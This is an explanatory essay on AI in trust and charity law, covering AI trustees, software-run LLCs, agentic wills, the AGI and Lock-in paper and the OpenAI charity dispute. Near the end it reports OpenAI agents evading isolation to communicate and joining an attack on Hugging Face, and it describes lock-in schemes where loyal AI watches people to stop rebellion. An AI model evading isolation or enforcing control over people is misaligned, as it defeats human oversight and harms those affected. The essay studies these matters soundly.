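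Courts have been able to soften the terms of old trusts partly because nobody can ask the founder. American judges have removed racial restrictions by inferring that the founder had a broader charitable intention, and an AI that faithfully simulated a bigoted founder would contradict that inference. Old emails also can't show how a founder's views would have changed after another fifty years of life. FFI Practitioner's *The Fifth Inheritance* raises a related worry about families who ask an AI which causes their grandmother would have funded. Succession used to force one generation to stop making decisions, which gave the next a chance to learn to make them.

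Murphy and Hirsch also warn that if the program counts as a way for the founder to keep control, the trust could lose its tax advantages and its protection from creditors. In a summary published by McGuireWoods, they conclude that a program could probably serve as a decision-maker under human oversight, but that whether it should is a separate question.

### Whether an AI can be a trustee

An AI cannot legally be a trustee today. According to Murphy, most American states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, to serve as trustees. English law also excludes AI because software has no legal personality, meaning it cannot own property, sue or be sued.

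Murphy and Hirsch suggest getting round this by making a limited liability company (LLC) the trustee. Its operating agreement would require a human manager to follow the AI's directions while watching for errors. In a more cautious version, the AI would only advise.

Another possible opening for AI is the "directed trust", in which an outside director controls some of the trustee's functions. According to FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, forty-seven states permit these trusts. In many of those states, the director need not be a fiduciary, a person with a legal duty of loyalty to someone else, and the trustee is not liable for following the director's orders. If those orders were based on an AI's advice, a beneficiary might be unable to hold anyone accountable for a bad decision.

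Brown (2025) argues in *AI and trusteeship* that AI should remain an assistant. English trustees may delegate some functions to agents, but the law assumes an agent is a legal person who can bear responsibility. Software can therefore keep accounts, calculate shares and analyse markets, but the trustee must make discretionary decisions.

Brown supports this with cases in which the obvious arithmetical answer was wrong. In one from 1987, an heir was entitled to 46/80ths of a trust's shares in a company that owned a Torquay hotel. He asked for the shares themselves, but they would have given him control of the company, and so more than 46/80ths of the value. The court had the shares sold on the open market instead. The case is a weak example for Brown's view that such decisions are beyond AI's current capabilities, because the extra value of a controlling stake is a standard idea in finance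 that current language models can explain.

His objection that AI reasoning is opaque also applies to human trustees, since, as he notes, English trustees do not have to disclose their reasons. His objection about liability is stronger. Careless trustees may have to repay a loss from their own money, and a program has no assets of its own. Rhee similarly concludes in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that nothing should run a company unless the law can impose duties on it and hold it to account.

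Brown is partly answering Anselmo Reyes, who argued in 2024 that AI could become an "acceptable trustee" and could help to run charitable trusts. Reyes expects AI to be more consistent than people and also cheaper, which would matter most to small charities. Reyes would appoint human "protectors" to assist it.

Brown also criticizes Zhaoyi Li's case for AI on company boards. In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, Li (2024) argues that the legal test should be whether an AI can fulfil a fiduciary's purpose, rather than whether it resembles a human fiduciary. She would have AI directors work alongside people, with adapted duties of care and loyalty. She accepts that they could be biased or opaque, handle ethical dilemmas badly, or dominate a board's discussions.

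The main attraction of AI trustees is independence. *The Independence Illusion* (Resnick 2026) describes how the board of Block, a payments company, approved paying $300 million for a struggling music service owned by a friend of Block's chief, Jack Dorsey. A court called the deal terrible but dismissed the shareholders' suit, because friendship alone does not disqualify a director in Delaware. Delaware also requires directors to be natural persons, and Resnick thinks it should reconsider that requirement if it really values independence.

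Charities have had the same problem, for example when a few families came to control the trust of 1518. An AI has no relatives to appoint, though it depends on whoever trains, hosts and updates it. Resnick replies that engineers can audit and correct software but cannot "patch a friendship". That is true, but somebody still needs the authority and a reason to inspect the software.

### Companies with no people in them

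The human manager in Murphy and Hirsch's plan may not be necessary. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that software could run a company that had no human members at all. He later set out the method in four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has it adopt an operating agreement that commits it to act as the software determines.
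3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The software still has no legal personality, but the company does, so it can own property, make contracts and sue. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replied that the founder could create two companies, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that each would still have a member. He added that one state allowing this would be enough, because other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

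In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted the legal argument and found it alarming. He thought software-run companies would do best in crime, since they are hard to catch and impossible to punish. Governments often cannot tell who controls the companies they register. States also compete for registrations, so a company could leave any state that tried to regulate it.

A memberless company acting as trustee would still need to satisfy each state's rules on who may serve as trustee. Bayern also accepts that the companies he describes remain subject to outside regulation and that a state could seek to dissolve one, but an official would first have to notice that something was wrong and act.

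### Trusts for AI companions

The problem of who will complain is worst when the money is for the AI itself. Crawford (2026) writes in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that American law now permits trusts for pets, frozen human remains and other non-charitable purposes. It would most likely also permit a trust to maintain someone's AI companion forever.

Crawford argues that the classical rule requiring identifiable beneficiaries was meant to ensure that somebody with a legal claim was watching the trustee, not to define whose welfare counts. Sir William Grant gave much the same reason for the rule in *Morice v Bishop of Durham*.

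If a trust paid to keep an AI companion running after its owner's death, the money would presumably go to the company that supplies the companion. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) describes how these relationships depend on continued payments and company policy. Users have grieved when an update changed a companion's character. If a company made such a change after the owner's death and kept charging the trust, there might be nobody with standing to object, since the companion cannot sue.

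Crawford also thinks that such trusts give trustees too much discretion and raise questions of fairness about who controls wealth. She would rename and reclassify them, impose stricter duties and more oversight, and limit how long the trusts last and how much money they can hold. These limits would reduce how much an unsupervised trustee could waste, but only the oversight would make up for the lack of a plaintiff.

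### A will that nobody can overrule

In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Botao Amber Hu and Iris Long (2026) describe an arrangement with no trustee. Their "agentic will" starts an AI agent when the will's author dies and gives the agent money to carry out instructions indefinitely. The project is speculative design, meaning that they built a working model of a possible future to see how people would react. Their website drafts and simulates wills but never activates them.

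An AI interviewer first helps the will's author decide what the agent may say, spend and refuse. The author can test the agent in a simulation and revise the will. Later, anyone who puts down a deposit can file a claim that the author has died, using official registries, witnesses or the author's long silence as evidence. Any authenticated sign of life cancels the claim. Hu and Long admit that money payable on death is in effect "a bounty on a life", and that their safeguards reduce this danger but do not remove it.

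Once the death is established, nobody can change the will. The agent runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single party can alter it. It spends no more than its investments earn. It can move to newer AI models but must still follow the original will. It stops only through a method the author accepted in advance, such as a vote of descendants or confirmation from a court.

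Early participants asked for very different things. One wanted the agent to keep retouching their photographs forever. Several Christians gave their agents perpetual charitable duties, and one participant hoped that an agent's good works might atone for a wrong after death. Tudor governments confiscated endowments that served a similar aim by paying priests to pray for the dead.

Hu and Long argue that removing human trustees also removes a safeguard. "Trust was the safety valve," they write. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and we have *The Trial* because Brod refused. They write that a faithful agent "would have lit the fire", but leave open whether anyone should want such an agent. They also note that even a blockchain lasts only while people maintain it.

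The history of charities supports only part of this argument. The act of 1601 was meant to stop trustees from disobeying, and English law came to rely on judges and *cy-près*, rather than disobedience, as the safeguard. Hu and Long's agent would have no trustee who could disobey, and no judge could intervene unless the agent's author had given a court the power to stop it. Even then, the court could end the agent but not improve its instructions.

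### A scholarship for young men

Suppose a mill owner dies in 1960 and leaves $500,000 to pay for "young men of the town" to study textile engineering at the local college. The fund earns 4 per cent, or $20,000 a year, and spends it all on scholarships. A woman applies in 1975, and the college closes the course in 1995.

Human trustees might well reject the woman. Philanthropy Roundtable's *You Can't Take It With You* describes a real Massachusetts case in which women were refused law scholarships that a donor had left to "young men". The trial judge ruled that the phrase meant young men and young women, and the state's highest court agreed, finding the words ambiguous in the context of the whole document. By 1995 the mill owner's trustees would have nobody left to pay, and could ask a court to extend the scholarships to other kinds of engineering. If they didn't, the attorney general or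 another interested party could, as *Beyond Donor Intent* explains.

An AI that applied the terms exactly would reject the woman in 1975 and everyone from 1995 onwards. It would keep perfect accounts and reinvest the income, and by 2025 the fund would have grown to about $1.6 million without paying for any students in thirty years. A judge could still change the terms or replace the trustee if somebody brought a case and an ordinary company held the money. If an agent like Hu and Long's held it, the judge might be unable to enforce the order.

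A settlor-trained AI might do better or worse, depending on the mill owner's papers. It could pay for other courses if the owner wrote about helping the town's children, or go on rejecting women if the owner wrote about a woman's place.

A program that followed a trust's terms exactly would have helped some of the charities that the commissioners investigated. It would have issued a demand for Sir Henry Leigh's rent for the poor of Woodford every Christmas. But at Thetford it would have kept distributing the original £35 a year, however much the land brought in.

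## Perpetual institutions in arguments about AI lock-in, and the OpenAI charity dispute

A program could pay out £35 a year at Thetford forever only if the money and the institution holding it also lasted forever. Around 2013, users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued about how likely that was.

### Compound interest and the death of institutions

They were responding to a claim the economist Robin Hanson had made five years earlier, which the post *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes. Hanson calculated that an investment earning 2 per cent a year would grow over 12,000 years by a factor of a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), even after allowing for only one chance in a thousand that anyone would receive it. He argued that people who care about the distant future should therefore be eager to invest for it. Hardly anyone does, and Hanson suspected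 that people would rather control the future than enrich it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that institutions do not last long enough to collect. By one estimate, 99 per cent of businesses and other organizations disappear each century. Gwern's main historical example was the waqf, a charitable endowment under Islamic law, which had to be perpetual. Founders created tens of thousands of them, but very few survive. None of the temples, hospitals and other endowed institutions of the Greco-Roman world survive.

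Another reply pointed out that Hanson had compounded the growth over 12,000 years but applied the risk only once. If the fund has a 1 per cent chance of being wiped out each year, its chance of lasting 12,000 years is about 4 in 10<sup>53</sup>. With an annual risk of 0.01 per cent, it is about 30 per cent.

The same calculation is easier to follow over 400 years, roughly the time since the statute of 1601. Money growing at 3 per cent a year after inflation multiplies by 1.03<sup>400</sup>, or about 136,000. The expected return is that figure multiplied by the chance that the institution survives all 400 years.

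| Mortality per century | Chance of lasting 400 years | Expected multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 million | 0.0014 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 14 |
| 50% | 6% | 8,500 |
| 1% | 96% | 131,000 |

Money invested at 3 per cent a year grows 19-fold in a century, so the founder breaks even on average if the institution has about a 95 per cent chance of failing each century. If that chance is 90 per cent, the founder gains on average, but after four centuries nothing is left in 9,999 cases out of 10,000.

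Nobody knows the true mortality rate, and one commenter argued that most of the expected value comes from the possibility that it is low. The arithmetic supports this, since a founder who sees a nine in ten chance that the rate is 99 per cent and a one in ten chance that it is 1 per cent should still expect a multiple of about 13,000. The commenter suggested that a world government of "patient immortals", or an automated legal system designed for stability, might bring the rate down that far. Others replied that a scenario can be easy to describe and still be unlikely.

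The economist Philip Trammell later questioned what the waqfs prove. A single conquest can close thousands of them, so a huge number of closures may reflect only a few events. If a wave of confiscation comes on average once in 200 years, a waqf has a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting a millennium, and there might easily be no survivors. Yet the chance of closure is only about 39 per cent a century, and at that rate the 400-year fund does very well. Gwern did not change his view, because the waqfs had failed despite having separate managers and endowments. Trammell's statistical argument is stronger, but it shows only that the closure rate could be low.

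English charities don't settle the question either. The income from Lady Campden's gift to Kensington grew by about 2.25 per cent a year between 1643 and 1881, even though none of it was saved. But that growth may not be typical, since Kensington became a rich suburb and people remember the Campden charities because they survived. Funds that survive can also shrink. Gwern cites the estate of the American Wellington R. Burt, whose trustees turned the equivalent of about $400 million into about $100 million over nearly a century, without scandal or confiscation. In England, the 21-year limit on saving up a charity's income would also restrict Hanson's fund.

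Gwern also objected that staff or followers of a passing ideology can take over a charity if its founding terms are loose, while a charity with rigid terms may stay faithful to them and become useless. Gwern compared this to the problem of choosing a goal for a powerful AI, and joked that founders needed a theory of "Friendly Artificial General Organizations".

### How an AI institution might keep its values

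Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman proposed something close to such a theory in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years, but they say much less about whether anyone would want to build them.

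The argument starts from the claim that an institution with AGI could preserve a whole mind instead of relying on a written deed. This mind could be an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had discussed hard cases at length with the founders. Officials could then ask it new questions.

Digital records need not decay if an institution keeps several copies. Suppose each bit of a file has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value for each bit, the chance of an error in any bit falls to about three in a million. With five copies, it falls to about one in a hundred million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that no single earthquake or fire could destroy them all.

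The next step is to build AI systems whose goal is to carry out the stored values. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. The paper argues that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's developers do, because it could use AI of roughly human ability, spend heavily on testing, and ban rival systems that were cheaper but less trustworthy.

Even a well-designed AI might change as it worked, so the institution could frequently reset its systems to a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind, explain the situation and ask for a judgment. It could also ask many copies with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote, which would cancel out random changes in a few of them.

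Finally, the institution would have to deal with outsiders. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that the institution already has unchallenged military and economic power. Loyal AI systems would do all the essential work, so a strike could not bring it down, and they could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rebellion. In the most extreme version, a separate AI would watch each person all the time. The authors think this would be affordable but probably unnecessary.

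They also go through the reasons why governments have changed or fallen in the past and explain how each might disappear.

| Past cause of change | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire | A world government, or something equally dominant |
| Ageing and death | Changes of leader in the Soviet Union and communist China | AI systems that do not age, with copies in many places |
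| New technology | The printing press, which helped Protestantism to spread | The end of major inventions, or a lead too large for rivals to close |
| Internal rebellion | Coups that soldiers led or allowed | Loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and officials |

The evidence on ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the two communist states. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing.

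For charities, the end of succession would matter more. The trustees of the 1518 trust passed their places on to their relations, but trustees that never died would have had no places to pass on. A legislature can still change a charity's purposes or take its property, as the Tudors did with the monasteries, and a charity has no army to resist. An AI charity under ordinary law would be just as exposed, so the claim about millions of years applies to something much more like a world government than a charity.

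### Whether learning would change the values

The authors themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that error correction doesn't stop a program from learning something that alters its goals. It only ensures that a computer stores data accurately and runs the program as written. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, copying the file would be enough to preserve them. But human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs about the world, and an AI's might be too.

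Resetting the AI helps only in part, because the fresh copy still needs information about the situation it is judging. Suppose that Gaspard Farrer had left an AI model of himself in 1928, along with his fund to pay off the national debt. Anyone consulting it in 2020 would have had to tell it about another world war and the end of the policy of repayment. If the model then recommended giving the money to other good causes, it would be hard to tell whether its values had drifted or the new information had changed its recommendation.

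*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a test for drift in which the original version of an AI receives a short, accurate summary of what the better-informed version now wants. If the original is confident that the better-informed version has broken a rule the original never wanted broken, that is a sign of drift. Whoever writes the summary can strongly influence the answer, so the paper proposes briefing several copies differently and having them discuss the case. If the copies still could not agree, a very cautious institution could choose a safe option and avoid the subject in future. In the extreme case, it would stop philosophical and technological progress altogether so that no new questions came up.

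That might well keep the values stable, but the consequences would be terrible. It is the rigid charity of Gwern's dilemma on the scale of a civilization, and it would stay faithful to its values by preventing anyone from finding out what was wrong with it.

Another weakness of majority voting is that copies of one AI share the same faults, so a vote will not remove a mistake that most of them make. The copies may also influence each other. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the AI company OpenAI, describes how about 1,200 of the company's AI agents found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated. In July 2026, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The episode shows that keeping AI systems separate can be difficult in practice, but it doesn't refute the proposal, because OpenAI had not designed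 those agents to guard an institution's values.

The authors are more confident about storing values and fending off outsiders than about alignment and drift. They admit they cannot rule out every source of drift, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

Rival governments that did not trust each other could create lock-in without conquest by jointly designing AI systems to enforce a compromise and giving them the military power to do it. Such a commitment would be far harder to break than a treaty. Leaders could also begin by seeking a few decades of stability and extend the arrangement later.

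The authors also see some merit in an institution that resists all change except through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The courts' *cy-près* power is a modest version of this in English charity law. But someone has to use the approved route, and nobody tried to at the National Fund for 90 years.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The OpenAI dispute has tested how firmly public officials will hold an AI developer to a charitable purpose. It concerns who controls a company that makes AI and is run by people, not an AI acting as trustee. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI added a for-profit business in 2019 and later proposed to restructure that business as an ordinary-looking company with shareholders. Critics, including Not For Private Gain, petitioned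 the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the charity.

Both officials investigated for months, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object, in return for 20 concessions. Microsoft came out of the deal with a stake of about 27 per cent, worth $135 billion, and the nonprofit with one worth $130 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main terms:

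- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and may remove them, as long as it keeps a special class of shares.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission.
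- The company must publish a report every year on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

The attorney general may also hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review the changes that require notice. This deals with the problem of cost, which stopped many parishes before 1597.

The memorandum relies on a California law that makes the attorney general the main supervisor of charitable trusts. The statute of 1601 is not cited in the memorandum, the argument of *AGI and Lock-in* or the LessWrong dispute, and it is not a common analogy in writing about AI.

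Some of the terms are weaker than they look. The attorney general must be notified of a change in the mission but cannot veto it under the agreement, and would presumably have to go to court to stop it. The nonprofit's board can also decide to give up its special shares, and the nonprofit would then lose most of its control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

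Not For Private Gain checked on OpenAI's progress again in September 2026. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, had testified that the committee formally asked twice for models to be delayed and met no resistance. So the committee has real power, but the campaign could find no sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the security failures that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

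Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the board of the company it was supposed to supervise. The agreement gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the nonprofit, and by September it had not named one. In 1629 the Lord Keeper refused to let the corporation of Morpeth escape investigation by acting as its own inspector. OpenAI's directors must at least attend yearly training on their separate duties to the two boards, although the company's compliance officer helps provide it.

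### Musk's charitable-trust claim

Musk instead sued as a donor. He had given OpenAI about $38 million, and he accused Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by turning the project into a business worth $800 billion. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that his lawyer compared the change to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

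OpenAI denied any breach. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had donated without conditions and so had no charitable trust to enforce, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The company also said that Musk, who now owned a competitor, was using the lawsuit to sabotage OpenAI. In April 2026, shortly before the trial, OpenAI asked the same two attorneys general to investigate him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

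Musk's expert witness traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Musk wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

The jury did not get that far, because it found that Musk had sued too late. A claimant has three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and Musk sued in August 2024. He said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that its for-profit business had been public since 2019. The nine jurors reached their unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence and less than two hours of deliberation. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez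 Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026).

No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust. The commissioners under the 1601 statute were much less troubled by delay, as the 36 years of arrears on Katherine Banne's gift show. They also didn't need a plaintiff with good motives, whereas much of the Oakland trial was about Musk's. A time limit can be useful, since investors and employees had built a large business in the meantime, but a donor who waits to see whether a charity will keep its promises may lose the right to complain when it doesn't.

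Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and said that the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Even if he overturned the finding on timing, he would still have to prove that his donations had created a trust.
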